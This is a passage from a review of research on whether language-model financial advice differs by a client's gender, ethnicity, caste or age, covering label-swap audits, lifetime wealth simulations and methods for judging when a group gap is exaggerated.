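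When prizes were $10 or less, the models often calculated which option was worth more on average, so the lotteries couldn't distinguish models that behaved very differently elsewhere. Differences appeared only when the researchers raised the stakes to at least $1,000. The Holt-Laury task that Mazyaki and colleagues used has a top prize of $3.85, so the fact that the GPT models made the same choices with female and male personas is weak evidence that they would give women and men the same advice.

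A model's survey answers predicted how risky its advice would be, although the survey asks about activities that a model can't do. Its lottery choices did not, even when the stakes were high. When asked how likely they were to take a skydiving class, xAI's Grok 4.20 chose 6 out of 7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra chose 3. People were about four times as likely to rate Grok's advice as the riskier of the two. The link between survey answers and advice also held loosely for five newer models, including GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

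Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models adapted their advice to the person asking. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. When the person who wrote the dilemma scored one point higher, the increase was about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that a model's own attitude matters more than the user's. The models saw only the text of the dilemma, not its author's survey answers.

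Fish and colleagues did not give the models demographic personas, and all the persona experiments described here used models released in 2025 or earlier, so none of these studies shows whether the newest models would still call nearly every woman risk averse. Given the finding that lottery choices don't predict advice, whether a model shows a gender gap in role-played gambles is also a poor guide to what it will recommend to a real woman.

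## Advice audits that change only a demographic label

Several researchers have used label-swap audits to test what models recommend to clients.

### One word, 33 models

Foltyn and Olsson ran the broadest of these audits. They gave 33 widely used models prompts that differed only in using the word "man" or "woman", and on average the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds. The gap persisted across the five companies whose models they tested, across older and newer generations, and across simpler and more complex models. A quirk in one company's training therefore can't explain the gap, and choosing a newer or more complex model isn't a dependable way to avoid it.

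Giving the models more information about the investor reduced the gap but did not remove it. That is what one would expect if a model uses gender to fill in what the prompt leaves out. Fuller information may also help explain why Choukhmane and colleagues found a gap of only 0.54 points with GPT-5.2, since people had written those messages about their own circumstances. But they tested one model, and the difference could just as well lie there. (They also found that women and men write different messages, which accounted for two-thirds of the total gender gap in GPT-5.2's recommendations.)

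Comparing "man" with "woman" can't show which of the two words changes the advice. A model might lower the recommended share for women, raise it for men, or do both. Sending the same prompt without a gender would help show which.

Two earlier studies with weaker designs had similar results. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, held 2,400 exchanges with GPT-4 in which the user's profession implied a gender. The model gave less risky advice to users in stereotypically female professions. Pay and job security also vary by profession, so part of that difference could be reasonable. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) swapped the gender in investment questions from the news site MarketWatch. The answers to women generally contained more traditional and safer investments, and more often included advice to get educated or consult a professional. One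 list of ways to make quick money included babysitting only in the version for women. The paper observed these differences in sample answers and did not measure an effect.

### What 1.8 percentage points costs

If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the assets that replace them, moving 1.8% of a portfolio out of shares lowers its expected return by 0.018 × 5, or 0.09 points a year. Over 40 years, this multiplies the final value of a lump sum by roughly (1 − 0.0009)⁴⁰, or 0.965, so the investor ends up with about 3.5% less, or $482,500 instead of $500,000. Someone who pays in the same amount every year loses closer to 2%, because most of the money is invested for less than the full 40 years.

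The investor gets a little safety in return. If shares fell by 40%, the more cautious portfolio would lose about 0.7 percentage points less of its value. The cost is also small compared with some others that women face. At the German bank that Bucher-Koenen and colleagues studied, expensive mixed funds cost clients roughly ten times as much over ten years as a 1.8-point difference in the allocation to shares would.

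The loss grows almost in proportion to the gap. A model that advised women to hold 10 points less in shares would cost them about 18% of a lump sum over 40 years. An average across 33 models can include some with gaps well above 1.8 points and others with none.

### Clients whose finances are spelled out

The three models in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* received much more detailed client descriptions, which specified each client's finances and risk tolerance. Only Claude Opus 4.7's advice varied with gender. Unexpectedly, the odds of receiving a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times as high for women as for otherwise identical men (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.73).

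An odds ratio is hard to compare with percentage points in shares, but the conversion is simple for one client the paper describes, a White man of 45 with moderate risk tolerance, a 30-year horizon and an income of $300,000. The models' answers for him were split between 60% and 90% in shares, and Claude's chance of choosing 90% was 17%. Multiplying the odds by 1.44 raises that to about 23% for a woman with the same profile. Since the two portfolios are 30 points apart, she would get about 1.7 points more in shares on average, nearly the same size as Foltyn and Olsson's gap but in the opposite direction. The researchers chose this client because small influences are easiest to see near the boundary between two recommendations. Most clients were not close to a boundary, and each model gave the same answer all five times for 83% to 92% of clients.

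Ethnicity made no detectable difference to the advice from GPT 5.5 or Claude. Gemini had a 37% chance of choosing 90% in shares for a White man, but only a 27% to 29% chance if the same man was Black, Hispanic or Asian. On average, this put 2.4 to 3 percentage points less in shares. The evidence for this effect is modest (*p* = 0.035). In a smaller run with Gemini's randomness turned down, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

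Age mattered more than either. With the time horizon still fixed at 30 years, Gemini and Claude each recommended about 6 points less in shares to this client at 62 than at 28. Nearly all of Gemini's reduction came before age 45, while more than half of Claude's came after. The small models in Liu and colleagues' attribution task, by contrast, gave gender far more weight than age. Adjusting somewhat for age is defensible even when the horizon is given, because a 62-year-old is less likely to live for another 30 years. A similar reason to adjust for gender is harder to find once the client has stated a risk tolerance.

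This audit doesn't necessarily conflict with Foltyn and Olsson's. They also found that information shrinks the gap, and the client descriptions in this audit contained a lot of it. The models could choose among only three portfolios, and the paper acknowledges that such a coarse choice can hide small effects. It also acknowledges that the clients' names, which signalled gender and ethnicity, may be a weaker cue than an explicit label.

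### Seven consumer chatbots

Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) ran the chatbot test that Quartz covered and published it in the *Journal of Financial Planning* in June. During one week in August 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity three questions about a household's emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and portfolio make-up. The head of the household was a White man, a White woman or an African American man.

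The portfolio answers show no consistent pattern. DeepSeek gave the African American man far more bonds than the other two households, while Meta AI gave him the largest allocation to shares of the three and gave the White woman the most bonds.

If each of these allocations comes from a single reply, chance could account for some of the differences. GPT-5.2's replies to the same message usually differ by several points, and variation that small would almost never produce DeepSeek's 45-point gap in bonds. But chance could still produce a gap that large if DeepSeek switches at random between two stock answers, such as a growth portfolio and an income portfolio. Asking it the same question 20 times for each household would have shown whether it does.

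The labels had a more consistent effect on emergency savings advice. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *研究：AI理財建議可能因性別、種族不同而有差異 學者提醒仍需專業判斷* (2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek tended to suggest larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Claude recommended $37,500 for everyone, the highest figure from any chatbot. A larger emergency fund is cautious advice because the money stays out of the market. It can be sensible for someone with an insecure income, but the prompts described households with the same finances.

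Most of the chatbots answered the retirement question with the 4% rule, under which a retiree withdraws 4% of savings in the first year and then raises the amount with inflation. Two recommended 5% for some households and 4% for others. On savings of $500,000, a household would withdraw $25,000 in the first year at 5% and $20,000 at 4%, with a greater risk of running out of money at the higher rate.

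### Models compared with professional advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy varied the description of the adviser instead of the client. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini to choose among seven portfolios, numbered from least to most risky, for the same ten fictional clients that the 190 private-bank advisers in their study had considered. One version of the prompt included a human adviser's demographic details and personal investments, and the other left them out.

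When the prompt included the adviser's demographic details and investments, Gemini's recommendations leaned strongly towards the adviser's own holdings, especially for the riskiest portfolios. The effect disappeared without these details, and ChatGPT showed almost no effect in either version. A firm that tells a model about its advisers could therefore pass their investment preferences on to clients. The prompt added the demographic details and the investments together, so it is unclear which of them influenced Gemini. The experiment also didn't test the effect of a client's gender, because each client's description stayed the same.

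Both models were more cautious than the human advisers, whose average choice was 3.68 on the seven-point scale. When not given the adviser's details, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower. Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that each step down the scale reduces returns by about one percentage point a year. For every 100,000 invested, they put the loss after 20 years at about 49,000 for Gemini's clients and 7,900 for ChatGPT's. Their abstract gives a much smaller cost, between 1% and 7% of final wealth. That doesn't fit Gemini's figure, since losing 1.15 percentage points a year for 20 years would reduce final wealth by about a fifth.

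The human advisers are a doubtful standard for the right amount of risk. They held 41% of their own money in shares, compared with 28% for their real clients, and their own tastes influenced what they recommended, so the gap between human and model advice may partly reflect the advisers' greater willingness to take risks. They also completed the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the paper appeared.

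### Gender, caste and district in India

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The requests came from invented Indian clients who differed in gender, age, education, employment and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. One set of prompts added the client's caste category, and another added one of 777 districts.

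In the set without caste or district, men had 60.1% more "total resources" than women before the advice and 46.8% more after it. These figures are GPT-4o's estimates, not its recommendations. The prompts gave no wealth or income, so GPT-4o invented amounts for each client and then projected how they would change if the client followed the advice. Assuming that a woman is poorer than a man with the same job and education may reflect or exaggerate real inequality in India, but it is not advice to take less risk. The measure is also odd because it adds a month's income to wealth and savings.

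The two percentages agree with the paper's table of gender differences but not with its table of descriptive statistics, where the averages imply gaps of 47.9% and 38.2%. The mismatch probably arises because the tables cover different ages. The averages in the descriptive table equal those calculated from only four of the audit's 13 ages (18, 25, 30 and 70), while the two percentages presumably cover all 13.

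Among those four ages, only the 70-year-olds had a large gap. Before the advice, GPT-4o assigned men of 70 about 54% more than women of 70. It assigned women of 18, 25 and 30 slightly more than men of the same ages, but those differences could be due to chance. The very large sums it generated for some older clients also pull up the averages. The median after the advice was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

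The clients' ages also undermine one of Mahajan's main conclusions, that naming a district sharply reduces the gender gap. The gap after advice was 46.8% without a district and 7.9% with one. But all the clients with a named district were 25, and among 25-year-olds without a district the gap was only 3.6%. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that a model relies less on gender when given a client's district.

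The wording of the answers is better evidence about risk. Mahajan counted the answers that contained a term from a list of risky assets, such as "equity" or "crypto".

| Set of prompts | Answers to women | Answers to men |
|---|---|---|
| No caste or district | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| With caste | 44.4% | 51.3% |
| With district | 33.5% | 42.9% |

The first difference could be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Nearly all answers to both men and women mentioned a safe asset. The count is crude because the list of risky terms includes "options". One of the paper's examples of cautious advice to a woman recommends "low-risk options", which would count as a mention of a risky asset.

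Mahajan also had a language model compare the paired answers, and in the set without caste or district it judged about 96% of the pairs to be biased. In one pair, GPT-4o told the man to start investing monthly in a balanced mutual fund and the woman to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of the 200 verdicts they checked. But the audit sent each prompt only once, so nobody knows how often the judge would have found bias between two answers to the same prompt. Some examples also fit the stereotype poorly. In one, GPT-4o suggested an emergency fund of six months' expenses for the man and three for the woman, the reverse of what several consumer chatbots did.

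Caste changed the topics of the advice more than gender did. India's government groups disadvantaged communities into Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, and everyone else falls into the General category. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes in 34% of its answers to General clients, 56% for Other Backward Classes, 71% for Scheduled Castes and 74% for Scheduled Tribes. Some of the extra mentions may be useful, since certain schemes are reserved for these groups. Mentions of risky assets changed much less, from 50% for General clients to 44% for Scheduled Castes, and the differences for the other two groups could be due to chance. Clients with no stated caste received much the same advice as General clients, so in this case the labels for disadvantaged groups clearly changed the advice.

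### Labels compared with the choice of model

The table covers only what the models recommended or mentioned and leaves out invented wealth. Figures marked with an asterisk are for the 45-year-old near a boundary, for whom effects are larger than usual.

| Label | Model | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not man | 33 models (Foltyn and Olsson) | Safer | 1.8 points less in share funds |
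| Woman, not man | GPT-5.2 (Choukhmane and colleagues) | Safer | 0.54 points less in share funds |
| Woman, not man | Claude Opus 4.7 (*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*) | Riskier | About 1.7 points more in shares* |
| Woman, not man | GPT-4o (Mahajan) | Safer | Risky assets in 4 to 9 points fewer answers |
| Black, Hispanic or Asian, not White | Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*) | Safer | 2.4 to 3 points less in shares* |
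| African American man, not White man | DeepSeek (Cude and colleagues) | Safer | 45 points more in bonds, on one question |
| Aged 62, not 28 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 (*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*) | Safer | About 6 points less in shares* |

Switching to a different model usually changes the advice more than switching the client's gender or ethnicity does. For the 45-year-old White man, Gemini chose 90% in shares 37% of the time and GPT 5.5 did so 4% of the time, and their average share allocations for him differed by about 10 points. Across all thousand clients in that audit, Claude recommended an average of 58% in shares and Gemini 53%. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's experiment, the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini was worth about one percentage point of return a year, more than ten times the cost of a 1.8-point gap in shares. The consumer chatbots' suggestions for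 emergency savings ranged from $19,500 to $37,500. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), the University of Georgia's summary of that research, presents inconsistency as the study's main finding.

Someone who asks several chatbots can see that they disagree and settle on something in the middle, but that doesn't remove the effect of a label. The gender gap Foltyn and Olsson found persisted across vendors, so a woman who did this would still tend to end up with a slightly safer portfolio than a man who asked the same chatbots, and she couldn't tell that from the answers she got.

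## Advice given to prompts that real people wrote

In most label-swap audits, researchers write the prompts, so the woman and the man ask the same question in the same words. Women and men who write their own prompts tend to word them differently. Choukhmane and colleagues measured how much this changes GPT-5.2's advice and how the differences in advice add up over a working life.

### How the simulation works

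The researchers recruited 1,000 US adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each person wrote three short messages to an AI adviser. The first described their situation, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to split their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed a check for AI-written answers and 15 whose messages were off topic or too vague, which left 952. The three messages totaled 97 words on average, and fewer than half the people mentioned a dollar amount.

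The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people who start work at 22 with no savings. Each year has four steps:

1. The simulation picks a real person's messages at random from those written by people of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any figures with the imaginary person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts for spending, safe assets, diversified share funds, individual shares and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
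4. The simulation draws the year's pay changes, job losses and market returns, which determine the person's income and savings for the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved. The person who wrote the messages wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of expenses in cash and investing perhaps 15–25% of pay. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for share funds.

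### The gap over a working life

The researchers ran the simulation once with only women's messages and once with only men's, keeping pay, job losses and market returns identical. With women's messages, the average equity share between ages 22 and 60 was 2.94 percentage points lower, and wealth at 60 was about $60,000 (4.1%) lower. The imaginary people saved nearly the same amount in both runs, so the wealth gap comes mainly from how they invested.

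A rough calculation supports this. In the simulation, shares return 6.4 percentage points a year more than bonds, so holding 2.94 points less in shares lowers the annual return by about 0.19 points, or 0.15 after tax. For someone who pays in the same amount every year for 38 years and earns about 5% after inflation, that reduces the final sum by a little over 3%.

The size of the wealth gap is uncertain. In a March 2026 draft, Choukhmane and colleagues reported almost exactly the same gap, with a standard error of 1.61 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 7%. In dollars, the standard error was $31,185, so the 95% interval for the dollar gap just includes zero.

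Women who followed the advice would still hold far more in shares than most people do now. The survey's respondents held around 30% in shares on average, and a third owned none, while the imaginary people who followed GPT-5.2's advice held about 65% on average.

Financial literacy and experience with AI mattered as well as gender. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less wealth than messages from those who got them all right. Messages from people who had not used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less than messages from those who had, mostly because GPT-5.2 advised them to save less. These comparisons may overlap. If fewer women than men answered all five questions correctly, the difference in financial literacy would explain part of the gender gap.

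### Separating the wording from the label

Some women's messages reveal their gender, so the lifetime gap could come either from what women write or from how the model responds to their gender. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues kept only the 789 people (83%) whose messages did not reveal their gender, even through words such as "mother" or "wife". Each time the simulation used one of these messages, it added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random, so a man's message carried the female label about half the time.

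The researchers then fitted this equation to the results:

*Y* = β₁*A* + β₂*L* + δ + ε

*Y* is the change in the percentage of savings held in diversified share funds that year. *A* is 1 if a woman wrote the message and 0 if a man did, and *L* is 1 if the label is "woman" and 0 if it is "man". δ is a separate baseline for each group of people with similar age, income and employment status, and ε covers everything else. β₁ is the wording effect, which the paper calls demand, and β₂ is the label effect, which it calls supply.

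A random gender label can't depend on what the message says, so messages labelled "woman" and messages labelled "man" have the same mix of topics, tone and finances on average. Any difference in advice beyond chance must therefore come from the label. Comparing people who chose to state their gender would not isolate the label's effect, because women who do so may also write more about children or debt. Wording is not assigned at random, so the wording effect includes every difference between women's and men's messages, whether or not gender is the reason.

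The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. For ethnicity, the researchers repeated the experiment with "I am Black", "I am Asian" and "I am White".

| Comparison | Writer's wording | Inserted label | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not man | −0.96 (0.15) | −0.54 (0.15) | −1.50 (0.21) |
| Black, not White | +0.66 (0.21) | +0.03 (0.18) | +0.69 (0.28) |
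| Asian, not White | −0.65 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.18) | −0.81 (0.31) |

The label accounts for about a third of the combined gender effect, but given the standard errors, the true fraction could be from about a fifth to a half. Women's wording also lowered holdings of individual shares, crypto and similar assets by 0.19 points, but the label did not. Neither the wording nor the label had a detectable effect on saving, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of several points.

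The ethnic labels had no detectable effect on the advice. For the Black label, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.4, which excludes an effect as large as the female label's. The interval for the Asian label extends to about −0.5, so an effect nearly that large remains possible.

The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty in the wording effects. The simulation used each set of messages about 50 times, and reusing one woman's messages 50 times provides much less information about women in general than using messages from 50 women. The standard errors are the same for the female label and for women's wording, which suggests that they don't account for this repetition. The problem is bigger for ethnicity, because only about 100 of the respondents were Black and about 60 were Asian.

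### Limits of the estimates

The label effect applies to a single year's advice, so it can't be compared directly with the lifetime gap. Vereckey's article from MIT's business school, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, attributes two-thirds of the wealth gap to wording and one-third to the label. The paper's March draft made the same claim, but the July version says the experiment does not break down the lifetime gap. Small yearly changes can build up, particularly because GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and seldom told them to rearrange what they already held. Running the whole simulation twice, once with every message labelled "man" and once with every message labelled "woman", would show how the label affects wealth over a lifetime.

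The experiment also leaves out the 17% of people whose messages revealed their gender. In the March draft, the gap between the equity shares recommended to women and men was 1.7 points when the writer's gender was explicit and 0.6 points when it was not. This is consistent with the model responding to stated gender, but people who mention being a wife or a father may also ask about different things.

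Choukhmane and colleagues repeated their main simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. These checks cover general patterns in the advice, such as how much people save, how their equity share changes with age and how they respond to losing a job, but not the gender gap or the inserted labels. The March draft does check the gender gap with Gemini 3 Flash, and found an overall gap of 0.9 points, compared with 0.8 for GPT-5.2. They tested the label effect only with GPT-5.2, though Foltyn and Olsson's audit of 33 models makes it unlikely that GPT-5.2 is unusual.

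### Whether the wording effect is fair

The men in the survey wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and the women wrote more about debt, certificates of deposit and credit unions. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, adds that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", and that the model responded by emphasising safer assets and an emergency fund. Much of this may be good advice, since someone with high-interest credit card debt should usually pay it off before buying shares.

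GPT-5.2 did respond sensibly to some topics. When a message mentioned inflation, recession or something similar, it recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding 2 points less in shares. When a message mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about 10 points less.

Messages that mentioned risk led to an equity share 2.1 points lower, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 follows people's stated risk tolerance. The researchers counted both "aggressive" and "conservative" as mentions of risk. They also counted "safer", a word that appeared in the survey question, so some people may have just repeated it.

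A better test of fairness would compare the advice with what each person wanted. According to the March draft, the survey included questions about respondents' risk preferences. If women and men with the same preferences received the same advice, the wording effect would mostly reflect what people want. If women still received safer advice, GPT-5.2 would be either inferring their preferences wrongly from how they write or responding to other differences, such as debt.

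A reasonable response to the topic of a prompt can still leave something out. A woman who asks about her grocery budget may also have a pension that she won't draw on for 30 years. A human adviser could ask her about it, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 had to answer after a single message.

### What the label may lead a model to assume

Choukhmane and colleagues don't claim to know why the female label lowers the recommended equity share. GPT-5.2 may be repeating a stereotype from its training data or using gender as a proxy for things the message leaves out, such as risk tolerance or job security. Choukhmane told Vereckey that women and men differ in life expectancy and income risk, so some differences in advice can be legitimate, though ideally users would see such assumptions in the model's answer.

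Income risk is the better of those two reasons, because insecure pay justifies holding less in shares. A longer life is a reason to save more, but not an obvious reason to invest more cautiously, because the money has to last longer.

Models do fill in missing financial details according to a person's identity. In Mahajan's audit, the wealth that GPT-4o invented for clients varied with caste as well as gender. It averaged about 82,000 rupees for clients from Scheduled Castes, 155,000 for those in the General category and 186,000 when the prompt did not state a caste. The difference between the last two averages could be due to chance.

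Something similar could explain part of the label effect in GPT-5.2, because the prompts included the imaginary person's income or savings only if the original writer had mentioned them. The researchers ran a version that gave the model all of this information, but they used it to check the general pattern of advice, not the label effect.

### Identity that the user doesn't state

A user's style might affect advice even when the content is the same. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested this on 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles. One used features that earlier research had found more common in women's language, such as "maybe", "don't you think?" and "we". The other was more direct. GPT-4 and three smaller models generally answered the first style in plainer, less formal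 language, although the results for resignation letters were weaker.

This doesn't show that the models assumed the writers were women. When Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common female or male name, the name made no difference to the replies. If the models had written more plainly because they thought the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect. The models may instead have been responding to hesitant or informal language, which would still affect women more if women write that way more often.

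Style could matter more in financial advice, because a model might treat "maybe" as a sign of reluctance to take risk. Van Koevering and Field did not test financial questions, and most of the models they tested are several years old. Their rewritten requests also contained far more of these features than real ones do. In a large collection of real messages to chatbots, only about 5% contained hedges such as "maybe". Rewriting the messages from Choukhmane and colleagues' survey in both styles, while keeping the facts and questions the same, would show how much of the wording effect comes from style.

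Occupation can also imply gender, as in the experiment by Etgar and colleagues. *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, by Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer, reports that people in stereotypically female professions received simpler, more patronising and less risky advice. Lower pay in those professions might justify the safer advice, but not the patronising tone. CTech's *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist* says ChatGPT gave this advice to users it identified as women, but the prompts varied only the profession.

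Names and dialect may affect a model's response more than an explicit statement of ethnicity such as "I am Black". Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have trained their models not to respond to explicit statements of race, and that this training may miss subtler cues. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, the modest evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to ethnicity came from clients' names, not explicit statements. Van Koevering and Field cite earlier research in which models responded to African American English with stereotypes or incorrect content, though not in financial advice.

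Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may know a user's gender or ethnicity without the user mentioning it again. FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) quotes researchers who warn about this. They found that five models suggested lower salaries for women than for men, but their experiment used stated identities rather than remembered ones. Choukhmane and colleagues sent each message to GPT-5.2 with no memory of earlier ones, so their results don't show what the model would recommend to someone who had mentioned a pregnancy or a husband months before.

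## How to measure whether a model exaggerates a group difference

An auditor has to know how large the gap in a model's advice should be before calling it exaggerated. In Foltyn and Olsson's test of 33 models, the advice for women put 1.8 percentage points less in share funds than the advice for men. If people with the same finances should get the same advice, all of that gap is error. If advice should reflect the average difference in what women and men want, the gap may be too small. Suppose the percentage that people want in shares has a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). The survey gaps in risk attitude, 0.17 to 0.40 standard deviations, would then correspond to 3.4 to 8 points, and the models' 1.8-point gap would understate the difference.

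Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups differently is sometimes correct. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. A survey can measure how much more cautious women are on average, but whether a woman should therefore get a safer portfolio is a question of value that no survey can settle.

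*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reuses only the value questions from that work, because a model can get a factual question wrong simply by not knowing the answer. Attribution tasks have the same ambiguity. A model that rates women and men as equally willing to take risks may not have learned the survey evidence, or its developers may have trained it not to distinguish between the sexes.

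### Three standards for advice

The simplest standard is that people in the same circumstances should get the same advice. The correct gap between groups is then zero, so an auditor can test a model without any data on people. Under this standard, no woman gets a safer portfolio because other women are cautious. The main objection is that two people with the same income and savings today may have different prospects, which a good adviser would take into account.

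A model could instead match the average difference between groups. When a message says little about the person, the group average provides some information, but it improves the model's guess very little. Suppose women want 5 points less in shares than men on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each sex. A model that recommended the overall average to everyone would typically miss what people want by 20.2 points (the root mean square error), compared with 20.0 for a model that used the correct average for each sex.

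The auditor would also have to choose which human difference the model should match. Women rate themselves as less willing than men to take financial risks, but CNNMoney's *Manage your money like a woman* (2010) reports that women and men both had about two-thirds of their 401(k) workplace retirement accounts in stocks in 2009. A model would therefore have to show a clear gap to match the self-ratings but no gap to match the holdings.

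The remaining standard is the individual's stated risk tolerance, which advisers' legal duties also emphasise. Models can use this information. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models with investor questionnaires, and all three gave substantially different risk scores when the assigned risk tolerance changed. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Matthias Rumpf and co-authors in which risk preferences affected models' recommendations far more than they affected recommendations from professional advisers or ordinary people.

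The main reply is that stated risk tolerance is an imperfect guide. Self-ratings predict people's lottery choices only weakly, and some women may call themselves cautious because others expect it of them. A person's willingness to take risks also differs from their ability to absorb a loss. Someone who enjoys risk but needs the money for a house deposit next year should probably keep it out of shares.

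For personal advice, the best test combines the first and last of these standards. Once a prompt gives the person's finances, plans and risk tolerance, a gender label adds little, so the gap between the advice given to women and men should be close to zero. The auditor should also check that a change in stated tolerance changes the advice as much for women as for men. Matching the human average makes more sense for attribution and role-play, where the purpose is to describe people.

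### Pay, career breaks and longer lives

The best argument for giving women safer advice is that single women expect lower pay and larger households in future, which makes them more vulnerable to financial shocks. In Bacher's (2025) life-cycle model of single women and men, this lowers women's best equity share even when their current circumstances match a man's. The model reproduces women's lower investment in risky assets without any difference in preferences. Part of the gap also arises because more single women live in poorer households, which invest less in risky assets.

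A small difference in expected pay can change the recommended equity share by as much as the gaps found in the audits. In the standard formula for the best equity share, *a*(1 + *H*/*W*), suppose *a* is 20%, savings *W* are $100,000 and secure future earnings *H* are worth $200,000. The best share is then 60%, but it falls to 56% if future earnings are worth 10% less. An assumption that women will earn less could therefore lower a model's recommended share for them by several percentage points, without any assumption about their attitude to risk. The pay assumption would still be wrong for many women, and the model could instead prompt users for their pay and family plans.

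Career breaks raise the same issue. *How women can best protect and grow their wealth*, marketing material from the Swiss bank UBS, gives an example in which Jane earns about $800,000 less than Joe over her working life and has 38% less wealth at 85. A short career break increases the shortfall to 43%. The break therefore reduces Jane's wealth by only about 8%, and lower pay accounts for most of the shortfall.

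Jane's lower earnings could justify taking less risk or more, because she has less room for losses but needs more growth to reach the same retirement income. CNNMoney argues that women should hold more in stocks, both because they need that growth and because they live longer. It cites financial planner Eleanor Blayney's rule that a man's percentage in stocks should be 110 minus his age, and a woman's should be 115 or 120 minus hers. At 45, a man would hold 65% and a woman would hold 70% or 75%.

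An academic paper covered in InvestmentNews' *Study* also starts from women's longer lives but reaches the opposite conclusion. It recommends that women hold much less in shares than advisers normally suggest and put 40% to 80% of their retirement assets into annuities that pay an income for life. Shares may grow enough to pay for the extra years, but an annuity removes the risk of outliving the money. If a model's output gives longevity as a reason for safer advice to women, it takes one side of this disagreement and should include the reasons for doing so.

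### A formula for exaggeration

When the right standard is the human average, a single number can express how far a model departs from it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, took a formula from the theory that people overweight a group's distinctive traits and applied it to language models:

believed mean of A = (1 + *g*) × true mean of A − *g* × true mean of B

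The right-hand side equals the true mean of A plus *g* times the true gap, A − B. The believed mean of A therefore moves away from B by a fraction *g* of the real difference. If the model distorts B in the same way, its believed mean of B is the true mean of B minus *g* times the true gap. Subtracting one from the other gives

believed gap = (1 + 2*g*) × true gap

A *g* of 0 means that the model's gap matches the real one, 0.5 means that it is twice as large, and −0.5 means that the model shows no gap. Below −0.5, the model reverses the direction of the gap. If the model distorts only one of the groups, its gap is instead 1 + *g* times the real one.

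Researchers can rearrange this to calculate *g* as half of (believed gap ÷ true gap − 1). In the Investment Game, men usually stake 10–15% more of the available money than women, so this example uses 12.5% as the true gap. Liu and colleagues had models split $10 between shares and a Treasury note, using returns from the full historical period. Llama's gap was 12% of the money and OLMo's was 6%. For Llama, *g* is half of (12 ÷ 12.5 − 1), or −0.02. For OLMo it is −0.26, because its gap was about half the human one.

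| Returns in the prompt | Llama's gap | Llama's *g* | OLMo's gap | OLMo's *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full period | 12% | −0.02 | 6% | −0.26 |
| Recessions only | 12% | −0.02 | 15% | +0.10 |
| Outside recessions | 8% | −0.18 | 6% | −0.26 |

The answer is imprecise because it depends on the estimate of the human gap. Llama's full-period *g* would be +0.10 with a human gap of 10% and −0.10 with a gap of 15%. The two tasks are also only roughly comparable. The Investment Game's gamble is much riskier than holding an index fund for a month, and its safe account never changes in value, while the price of a ten-year Treasury note does. People usually play the game for real money, and Liu and colleagues used personas invented by another language model, not sampled from the population.

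Calculating *g* from the gap between groups is safer than calculating it from one group's average. In Song et al.'s experiment, GPT-4o made the residents of every city too cautious. Sydney's figures alone would give a *g* of 3.3, and Nanjing's alone would give −0.8. Using the gap between the two cities cancels that general error and gives a *g* of 1.3.

### Results for political parties

Jeoung and colleagues tested the formula on politics. In a US election survey, Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on scales for ten issues, such as whether government or private insurance should cover medical costs. The researchers asked six models where each party stood on the same scales, and compared the models' answers with survey respondents' guesses.

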